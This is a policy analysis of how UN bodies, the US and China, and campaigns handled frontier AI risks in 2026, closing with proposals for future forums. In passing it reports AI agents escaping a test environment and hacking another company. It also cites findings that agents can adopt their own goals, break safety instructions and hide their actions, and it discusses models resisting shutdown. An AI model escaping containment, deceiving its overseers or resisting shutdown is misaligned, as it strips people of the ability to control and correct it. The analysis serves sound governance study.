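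On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel by recorded vote rather than by consensus. The Secretary-General had chosen them from about 2,600 candidates, and the United States requested the vote, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. United Nations records show that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Over 70 member states did not take part. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter".

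Negotiators seeking agreement on the resolution that created the Panel dropped its early-warning role and any say on military AI. Appointing the Panel's members by vote protected it from further concessions, because under consensus the United States could have left the Panel without members or bargained over who they were.

### Two days in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* adds that more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organizations from outside government attended.

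Governments negotiated no text there. Instead, the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released an 18-page summary under their own names on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The summary is on the second rung of the ladder, alongside the messages from the Internet Governance Forum.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

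- AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build the capacity to use it;
- gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so cooperation and investment are essential;
- developers and governments must consider human rights, and in particular the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system;
- no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

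None of the four areas is a limit on what anyone may build. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to include such limits, among them prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance and on AI that enhances chemical or biological threats. The four areas also do not include severe risks from advanced models, although the Panel had presented its findings on those risks in the same hall.

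The co-chairs didn't need anyone's consent for their summary, so the consensus rule cannot directly explain this, but they did depend on goodwill. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* credits them with careful political work to keep all member states on board, including in how they grouped the topics. The co-chairs also recorded that states still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

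States differed even on human rights, the third area. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, compared their written statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77 but raised human rights in its own statement.

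### What the Panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) issued a preliminary report on 1 July, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes some findings from the Panel's report. The United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and the rest of the world about 10%. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. Bengio said in the release accompanying the report (United Nations, 2026) that science "currently cannot guarantee"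 that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicize the Panel's evidence.

The first thematic brief came out on 21 September. That summer, AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people can reliably control such agents. The incident pointed to neglected basic cybersecurity, but the Panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

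The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It does not predict a severe case, and it does not treat uncertainty about one as evidence that these systems will stay controllable.

The UN's 193 member governments would probably not have agreed on those sentences. The resolution that set up the Panel uses the word "risks" only once, between "opportunities" and "impacts". The Panel also worked quickly, publishing in September on an incident from July instead of waiting for its annual report. In August, Tanner and colleagues had listed the topics of the coming briefs as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, so the Panel seems to have added this one on its own initiative. The clause on thematic briefs restored some of the early-warning role that governments had taken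 away from the Panel.

### Control, access and who decides

The United States objects that these bodies could lead to global governance of AI. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejects all efforts "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Kratsios repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi eight days after the vote on the Panel. At another Council meeting in September 2026, he said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to de Mooij's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

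The US government has given several reasons. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* cites the July 2025 AI Action Plan, in which the administration complained that international efforts tend to promote burdensome regulation and are increasingly open to Chinese influence. The administration would rather set standards by exporting American technology. Its domestic policy is consistent with this position. In a June 2026 executive order, it asked developers for early access to their most capable models but ruled out compulsory licensing.

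Nothing the UN has adopted on AI gives it control over anyone. It has set up a panel that may not recommend policy and a two-day annual meeting. But the worry about a drift toward central control has some basis, because two of the 2025 drafts would have had governments negotiate a resolution or a declaration on AI governance by 2027, and supporters of those drafts presumably still want one.

China, by contrast, has supported the UN bodies. Its deputy foreign minister welcomed the Panel and the Dialogue as "a significant step forward" (Ma 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). China has since focused on helping developing countries build AI capacity, through a Group of Friends at the UN and a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish that organization, though none was Western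 and few were African. China gives up little by supporting the UN bodies, because they cannot examine its military AI or tell it what to do, and American opposition makes China look cooperative by comparison.

Most other governments are chiefly concerned with access to AI. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organizers received before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). According to the blog EJIL: Talk!, access is the only recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments, and the statements included little about a forum to keep AI development from endangering peace and security.

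These priorities are reasonable for a country with few data centres and no company to regulate. Getting around an American veto would therefore not by itself produce strict rules for frontier models. States without frontier developers hold a large majority in the Assembly, and they would probably put funding and technology first when they voted.

### Does it help to keep the science apart?

The Panel's brief is much blunter than any AI text that states have negotiated. According to the UN's release, the Panel's findings need no UN review or approval, so no delegation could dispute the phrase "loss of control" before publication. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, by consensus, and some have used this to soften sentences they disliked. But they also find it harder to disown a summary they have approved. No government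 has approved anything the AI panel has written, so any of them can dismiss it.

Separation also shifted objections to the Panel rather than preventing them. States bargained over what the Panel may study before it existed, and the United States then contested its membership. The next opportunity to object is the Compact's review in September 2027, when the Assembly may decide whether the terms of reference of both bodies continue. The resolution does not specify what happens if the Assembly decides nothing. Some participants in a discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues thought the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more session, although the resolution provides for annual meetings. Panel members serve until February 2029. A lone objector could not close either body because the Assembly can vote, but both rely on existing UN resources and voluntary donations, and large donors can decline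 to give.

Some researchers doubt that the Panel is independent enough. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the report never established how the Panel secures its independence or could demonstrate it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a former negotiator for the Group of 77 describes a fragile balance between governments, which want assessments that fit political realities, and scientists, who need freedom from politics. The September brief is reassuring because it criticized the safeguards around a leading American company's agents when the American government was already hostile to the Panel. Whether the Panel would be as direct about a Chinese company is untested.

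The Panel may have been free to write this because nobody had to act on it. In the WSIS review of December 2025, the same governments agreed only to "note" the work on the Panel. The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have to get governments to agree on priority areas for AI governance, and delegates will have the Panel's next annual report. If loss of control is one of those areas, the science will have influenced a negotiated text for the first time. A government that opposes including it will have the usual means of keeping it out.

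## What does this record imply for governing frontier AI risks?

Calls to govern frontier AI usually combine several tasks. On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A government that would accept shared test methods might refuse inspectors, so it makes sense to judge the tasks separately. The entries below are estimates based on how the other UN technology talks went.

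| Task | Who could block it | Who gains most | Can others check compliance? | How soon would a rule need revising? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Donors, companies that withhold data, or the General Assembly in 2027 | States with few experts of their own | Little to comply with | Within months | UN panel on AI (success so far) |
| Incident reporting | Whoever had the incident | Anyone exposed to the next one | Poorly, since a hidden incident looks like no incident | About yearly | Cyber contact directory (success) |
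| Common testing standards | The United States, China and major developers | Companies selling in many countries, and states that cannot run tests | Well, if a second tester can use the same model | Within months | Internet standards, which engineers wrote outside the UN (success) |
| Prohibited uses or capabilities | Any state that wants to keep the option | Likely victims | Uses often leave traces, while capabilities need testing | Slowly for uses, quickly for capabilities | Blinding lasers (success) or autonomous weapons (no ban so far) |
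| Limits on development | The United States or China | States that fear accidents or have fallen behind | Partly, by watching chips and electricity | Within months | Nuclear ban treaty (no owner joined) |

### Evidence, alerts and tests

Governments have already given the UN's scientific panel the job of gathering evidence, and it can publish without their approval. But the panel cannot require developers to provide records, so it depends on what they publish or choose to share.

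Incident reporting is most like the UN directory of cyber contacts, which rival governments accepted because it demanded little of them. But while a hospital under cyberattack wants help, an AI developer whose model has escaped a test environment may not want to report it. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, there was an outside victim, but no outsider would witness an escape that stayed inside one company's data centre. A reporting rule would therefore need penalties for concealment and protection for employees who speak up, which only national law can provide.

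Governments negotiating common tests could run into the same trouble as the weapons talks. In September 2026, negotiators deleted the requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable and reliable, after delegations disagreed about what such words meant. A testing standard can avoid some of this trouble if it specifies only how to measure something, such as how often a model gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon. Each government would then decide what rate is too high.

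Engineers agreed on internet standards without waiting for governments, but they could see at once whether two networks connected. AI safety tests give less certain answers because, as the UN panel found, current training methods can lead agents to hide what they are doing. Chinese and Western scientists issued IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* in Beijing in 2024. It would require developers to demonstrate convincingly that their models will not cross agreed lines, but outsiders would still have to judge the demonstration.

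### Bans and limits

A ban is most likely to succeed when almost no government wants what it forbids. The closest AI equivalent to blinding lasers is letting a model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans should keep that decision. A text backed by more countries would probably change little at first, but it could make a later reversal harder.

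Bans on capabilities are harder to agree on because many capabilities are useful. A model that finds flaws in software can help repair a power company's network or break into it, and governments want to do both. The likely compromise is a ban on "uncontrolled" or "irresponsible" systems. Such a ban would let each government decide that its own systems are allowed, as the 2023 conclusion on autonomous weapons does.

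Limits on AI development look most like the past failures. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate and keep the technology under human control, but the Chinese account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Other governments could outvote the United States in the General Assembly, but American companies would keep developing models as before.

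### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Most armies owned landmines, but only a few companies in a few countries build frontier models. A strict treaty among all states except the United States and China would cover only about a tenth of the computing power that the UN panel counted, far too little to make up for leaving those two out. An agreement between those two governments alone could cover the other nine-tenths.

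Other countries still have some leverage, because frontier developers depend on chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, chips from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and want customers everywhere. These countries could in principle make access to their supplies and markets conditional on safety rules, much as the United States and the European Community used their markets to set the terms of the WTO. But they would risk retaliation from the United States, which few of them could easily withstand.

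Private ownership also complicates governance, because UN texts address governments, while companies control the models and test results and employ most of the people who understand them. A company can impose a limit that its own government dislikes. Early in 2026, for example, Anthropic refused to remove limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance from a $200 million contract with the US military, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for international prohibitions. No UN text required this refusal, and a competitor could accept the terms Anthropic rejected.

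AI capabilities change much faster than the talks progress. The UN panel estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow 11- to 64-fold during a two-year mandate like the weapons group's, and a definition based on what models could do at the start would be out of date by the end.

Models are also harder to count and to destroy for good than weapons such as mines, because a model is a set of files that someone can copy in hours and hide on ordinary storage. Once a company publishes those files or a thief takes them, a ban on possession is close to unenforceable, so the most important safeguards have to come before release.

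Agreement on keeping AI under control is easier in one respect than agreement on weapons, because a country that keeps control of its own AI also protects itself, while giving up a weapon usually makes a country weaker. Governments can therefore share an interest in avoiding loss of control even while they compete. That shared interest helps most with alerts and safety methods, because a government that learns how to keep a model under control has good reason to use the method whatever its rivals do.

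The shared interest helps less with limits on development. Even if both countries would be safer going slowly, each may want the other to slow down while it keeps going. They may also disagree about where the danger lies. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that thinks the main risk comes from the other country's models has a reason to speed up.

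### Everyone, the leaders or the engineers

Universal forums are most useful where harm can start anywhere. Someone who wants a model's help to make a pathogen can work in any country with an internet connection, and a criminal ban has a gap wherever a government has not adopted it. People in countries without AI companies also bear risks they had no part in choosing, and an agreement between the United States and China would not give anyone else a say. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, complained that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

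Critics argue that universal forums leave out whatever the United States rejects. *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that Guterres called for far-reaching worldwide controls at the UN's first AI dialogue in July. The co-chairs' summary of that dialogue contained no limits on what anyone may build. Supporters can reply that the General Assembly can decide by vote instead of consensus, and that even a weak criminal norm would be useful if every country wrote it into law.

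Negotiating first among the leading AI states would limit the talks to the governments whose participation is necessary. Only they can report most of the serious incidents at the frontier, slow a dangerous project or open a large data centre to inspectors. With two main parties, neither can leave the compromises to others, as States 6, 8 and 9 hoped to do in the five-state example. But the two may agree only to leave each other alone, and everything depends on their relationship. Supporters can answer that a limited deal need not exclude anyone permanently, and that waiting for 193 governments also has drawbacks.

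Technical bodies can revise a test as soon as developers learn to pass it without making their systems safer. They can also admit engineers whom some government would keep out of a UN meeting. But a voluntary standard cannot make a company give up something profitable, and neither can the Internet Governance Forum. Governments can later make a tested standard binding by writing it into law or into their AI purchasing contracts. The standard has to exist first, which is a good reason to start developing it before the political disputes are settled.

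These arguments apply to different tasks, so governments do not need to choose a single forum. The main risk in using several is that governments will treat each one as an excuse to leave the difficult part to another.

### The red lines call

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 as the General Assembly opened its eightieth session, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Its supporters include more than 300 prominent people, 15 of them winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

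The organizers chose red lines partly because they consider them feasible. They recommend them as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", a phrase that critics of consensus use as an insult. A low common denominator is fine if it rules out a catastrophe. But some of the campaign's examples go well beyond what states have accepted. One is a ban on weapons that kill without "meaningful human control", which governments have discussed in Geneva since 2014 without reaching agreement.

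Another example is a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". Governments could probably accept this ban because a company can comply by authorizing the work. But the exception removes much of the protection, since an AI could legally design its successor with a manager's written approval.

The campaign says it has held six workshops in five countries and engaged diplomats from more than twenty. Six subjects kept coming up: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is real progress on an agenda, but people who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already. The weapons talks also show that states can agree on a subject and still be far from agreeing on the wording.

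Governments took few of the diplomatic steps the organizers had proposed. The organizers wanted states to endorse some red lines at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and the UN dialogue to list more in July. Their progress report mentions a workshop during the summit but no endorsement by states, and the dialogue's summary contained no prohibitions. With less than a month before the deadline, no government appears to have begun negotiating a treaty on red lines.

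The campaign also counts US Vice President Vance among leaders who support binding international guardrails. That is hard to reconcile with the position Trump took in Shenzhen.

One criticism of the call is that it endorses no particular line, so people can sign it while disagreeing about what to ban. The organizers reply that scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions together. Leaving the definitions open was sensible for collecting signatures, but the disagreement would return in a negotiation. Others may object that the deadline was never realistic, since the cyber norms took about eleven years. The organizers answer that waiting leaves less room for effective action. They may be right, but the urgency does not make governments negotiate faster.

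### An inspection agency

The red lines campaign also proposes a technical verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Türk has called for independent verification too, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). No such agency for AI exists, and no government appears to have opened formal talks to create one.

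The usual objection is that inspectors can't measure an algorithm the way the IAEA measures uranium. Supporters of inspection can reply that training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, both of which are visible. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre and compare their activity with what the operator had declared.

This would help with very large training runs, but it has gaps. More efficient methods reduce the number of chips a given capability requires, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Inspectors also cannot tell from a chip's location who is using it. AsiaOne reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. An inspector at such a data centre would need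 customer records as well as a count of the machines.

Companies also fear that inspectors would leak their secrets. Nuclear and chemical plant operators had similar worries, and governments addressed them by limiting what inspectors may see and publish. But an AI company's most valuable secret, unlike a chemical company's, can fit on a memory stick, so AI inspections would need stricter protection, perhaps by running all tests on the developer's own machines.

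The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, may be a better model than the IAEA in that a lone government cannot block a surprise inspection of itself. Any member can demand such an inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The convention's agency has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. However, no member is known to have demanded a surprise inspection, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

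### Washington and Beijing

The quickest agreement of 2026 was made outside the UN. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Six days later, after a summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments had announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue.

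The United States and China have not agreed on what to call their dialogue on AI. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing announced an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Each government published its own version, whereas delegates at the UN would have had to settle on one name, as they did for the cyber mechanism.

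The two sides could move quickly partly because they left so much open. In mid-November, their public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

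After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. That same week in Geneva, American diplomats helped keep a treaty mandate out of the decision on autonomous weapons. These positions are compatible, because a human can approve a major operation in which thousands of drones then choose their own targets, and an oral understanding between two presidents creates no legal duty. This suggests that the United States objects more to binding multilateral rules than to human control.

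The bilateral route has produced little. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought working groups could keep problems from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and argue that the US and China need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. That is a fair defence of a modest arrangement, but nobody will know whether the channel works until one government has to admit something embarrassing to the other.

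New American chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal also threaten the current détente between the US and China, according to analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). The Americans kept export controls out of the alert proposal, which protects the channel from the chip dispute. But this also removes the most obvious thing to offer in a package deal, since access to chips is what China might most want in return for accepting limits.

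### The network of institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced models, and in November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed a network of these institutes. Britain and the United States belong to it, but China does not. In their third joint exercise, in July 2025, members tested AI agents in several languages, partly to learn how much a test's set-up affects its result.

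The network shows that governments can work together on methods without first agreeing on policy. Even so, its members had to adapt to the most reluctant of them. In June 2025 the United States removed "safety" from its institute's name, and that December the network adopted a new name that mentions measurement, evaluation and science but not safety. The new name mattered little if the tests stayed the same, and it probably helped to keep the United States involved.

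Two criticisms of the network are more serious. It cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release, and it does not include China, which has the second-largest share of computing power. Its defenders can reply that companies cooperate more readily with testers who are not also regulators, and that the American and Chinese governments now plan to compare testing practices. If both governments used the same tests, Chinese membership would matter less. The red lines campaign sees a role for the network in verification, but the institutes rely on companies' cooperation and could lose some of it by inspecting them.

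### Choices for the next forum

AI negotiators could vote on matters that do not need the consent of the countries building frontier AI, such as agendas, expert appointments and the admission of observers. A vote to limit development would achieve little without the United States and China, which could carry on as before, as the countries that lost the Dubai telecommunications vote did. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a useful intermediate rule for substantive decisions. If its members cannot reach consensus, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours while they keep trying, after which a two-thirds majority can decide.

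A deadline puts pressure on a government only if the government would lose something by missing it. The red lines campaign set a date, but no forum would close and no mandate would expire if governments missed it. The September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact is a better opportunity, because governments that value the UN panel or the AI dialogue will want to secure its future. A body for frontier AI could be permanent, so that opponents cannot close it by waiting for its mandate to expire. Its work programmes could last six or twelve months, so that supporters cannot postpone everything.

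Governments should not approve the panel's scientific findings line by line, but at present they can ignore them. One remedy is to require each government with frontier developers to publish a response to every brief within a fixed time. A government could reject the findings but would have to give reasons. This asks for much less than a policy commitment, so even a reluctant state might not block it.

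**Narrow prohibitions.** An AI ban could depend on the designers' intent, as the laser protocol does. It might forbid deliberately training a model to resist shutdown and then releasing it. Safety researchers sometimes train badly behaved models to study them, so the rule would need an exception for contained experiments. It would also miss a model that learned to resist shutdown by accident, a case that worries the UN panel more. A narrow ban based on intent would be achievable and worth having, but it would need to be accompanied by tests for the behaviour, whatever its cause.

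The CCW can add protocols, but in practice each one has needed new consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure for updating technical lists. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in England in March 2018, members added that family of chemicals to the list of banned agents, and the change took effect in June 2020. Twenty-seven months is quick for a treaty but would be far too slow for a threshold on model capabilities. An AI agreement could let a technical committee update its thresholds every few months, with each update taking effect unless a set share of members objected. The United States and China would probably each insist on the right to block an update alone. Even then, silence would count as consent, and an update would not need a new conference.

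The US–China alert channel could similarly admit Britain, France or any other country with a frontier developer later, if its founding terms allowed it. Neither government has publicly mentioned such a provision. Including one would be easier now, while the terms are unwritten, than after the channel has carried its first alert.
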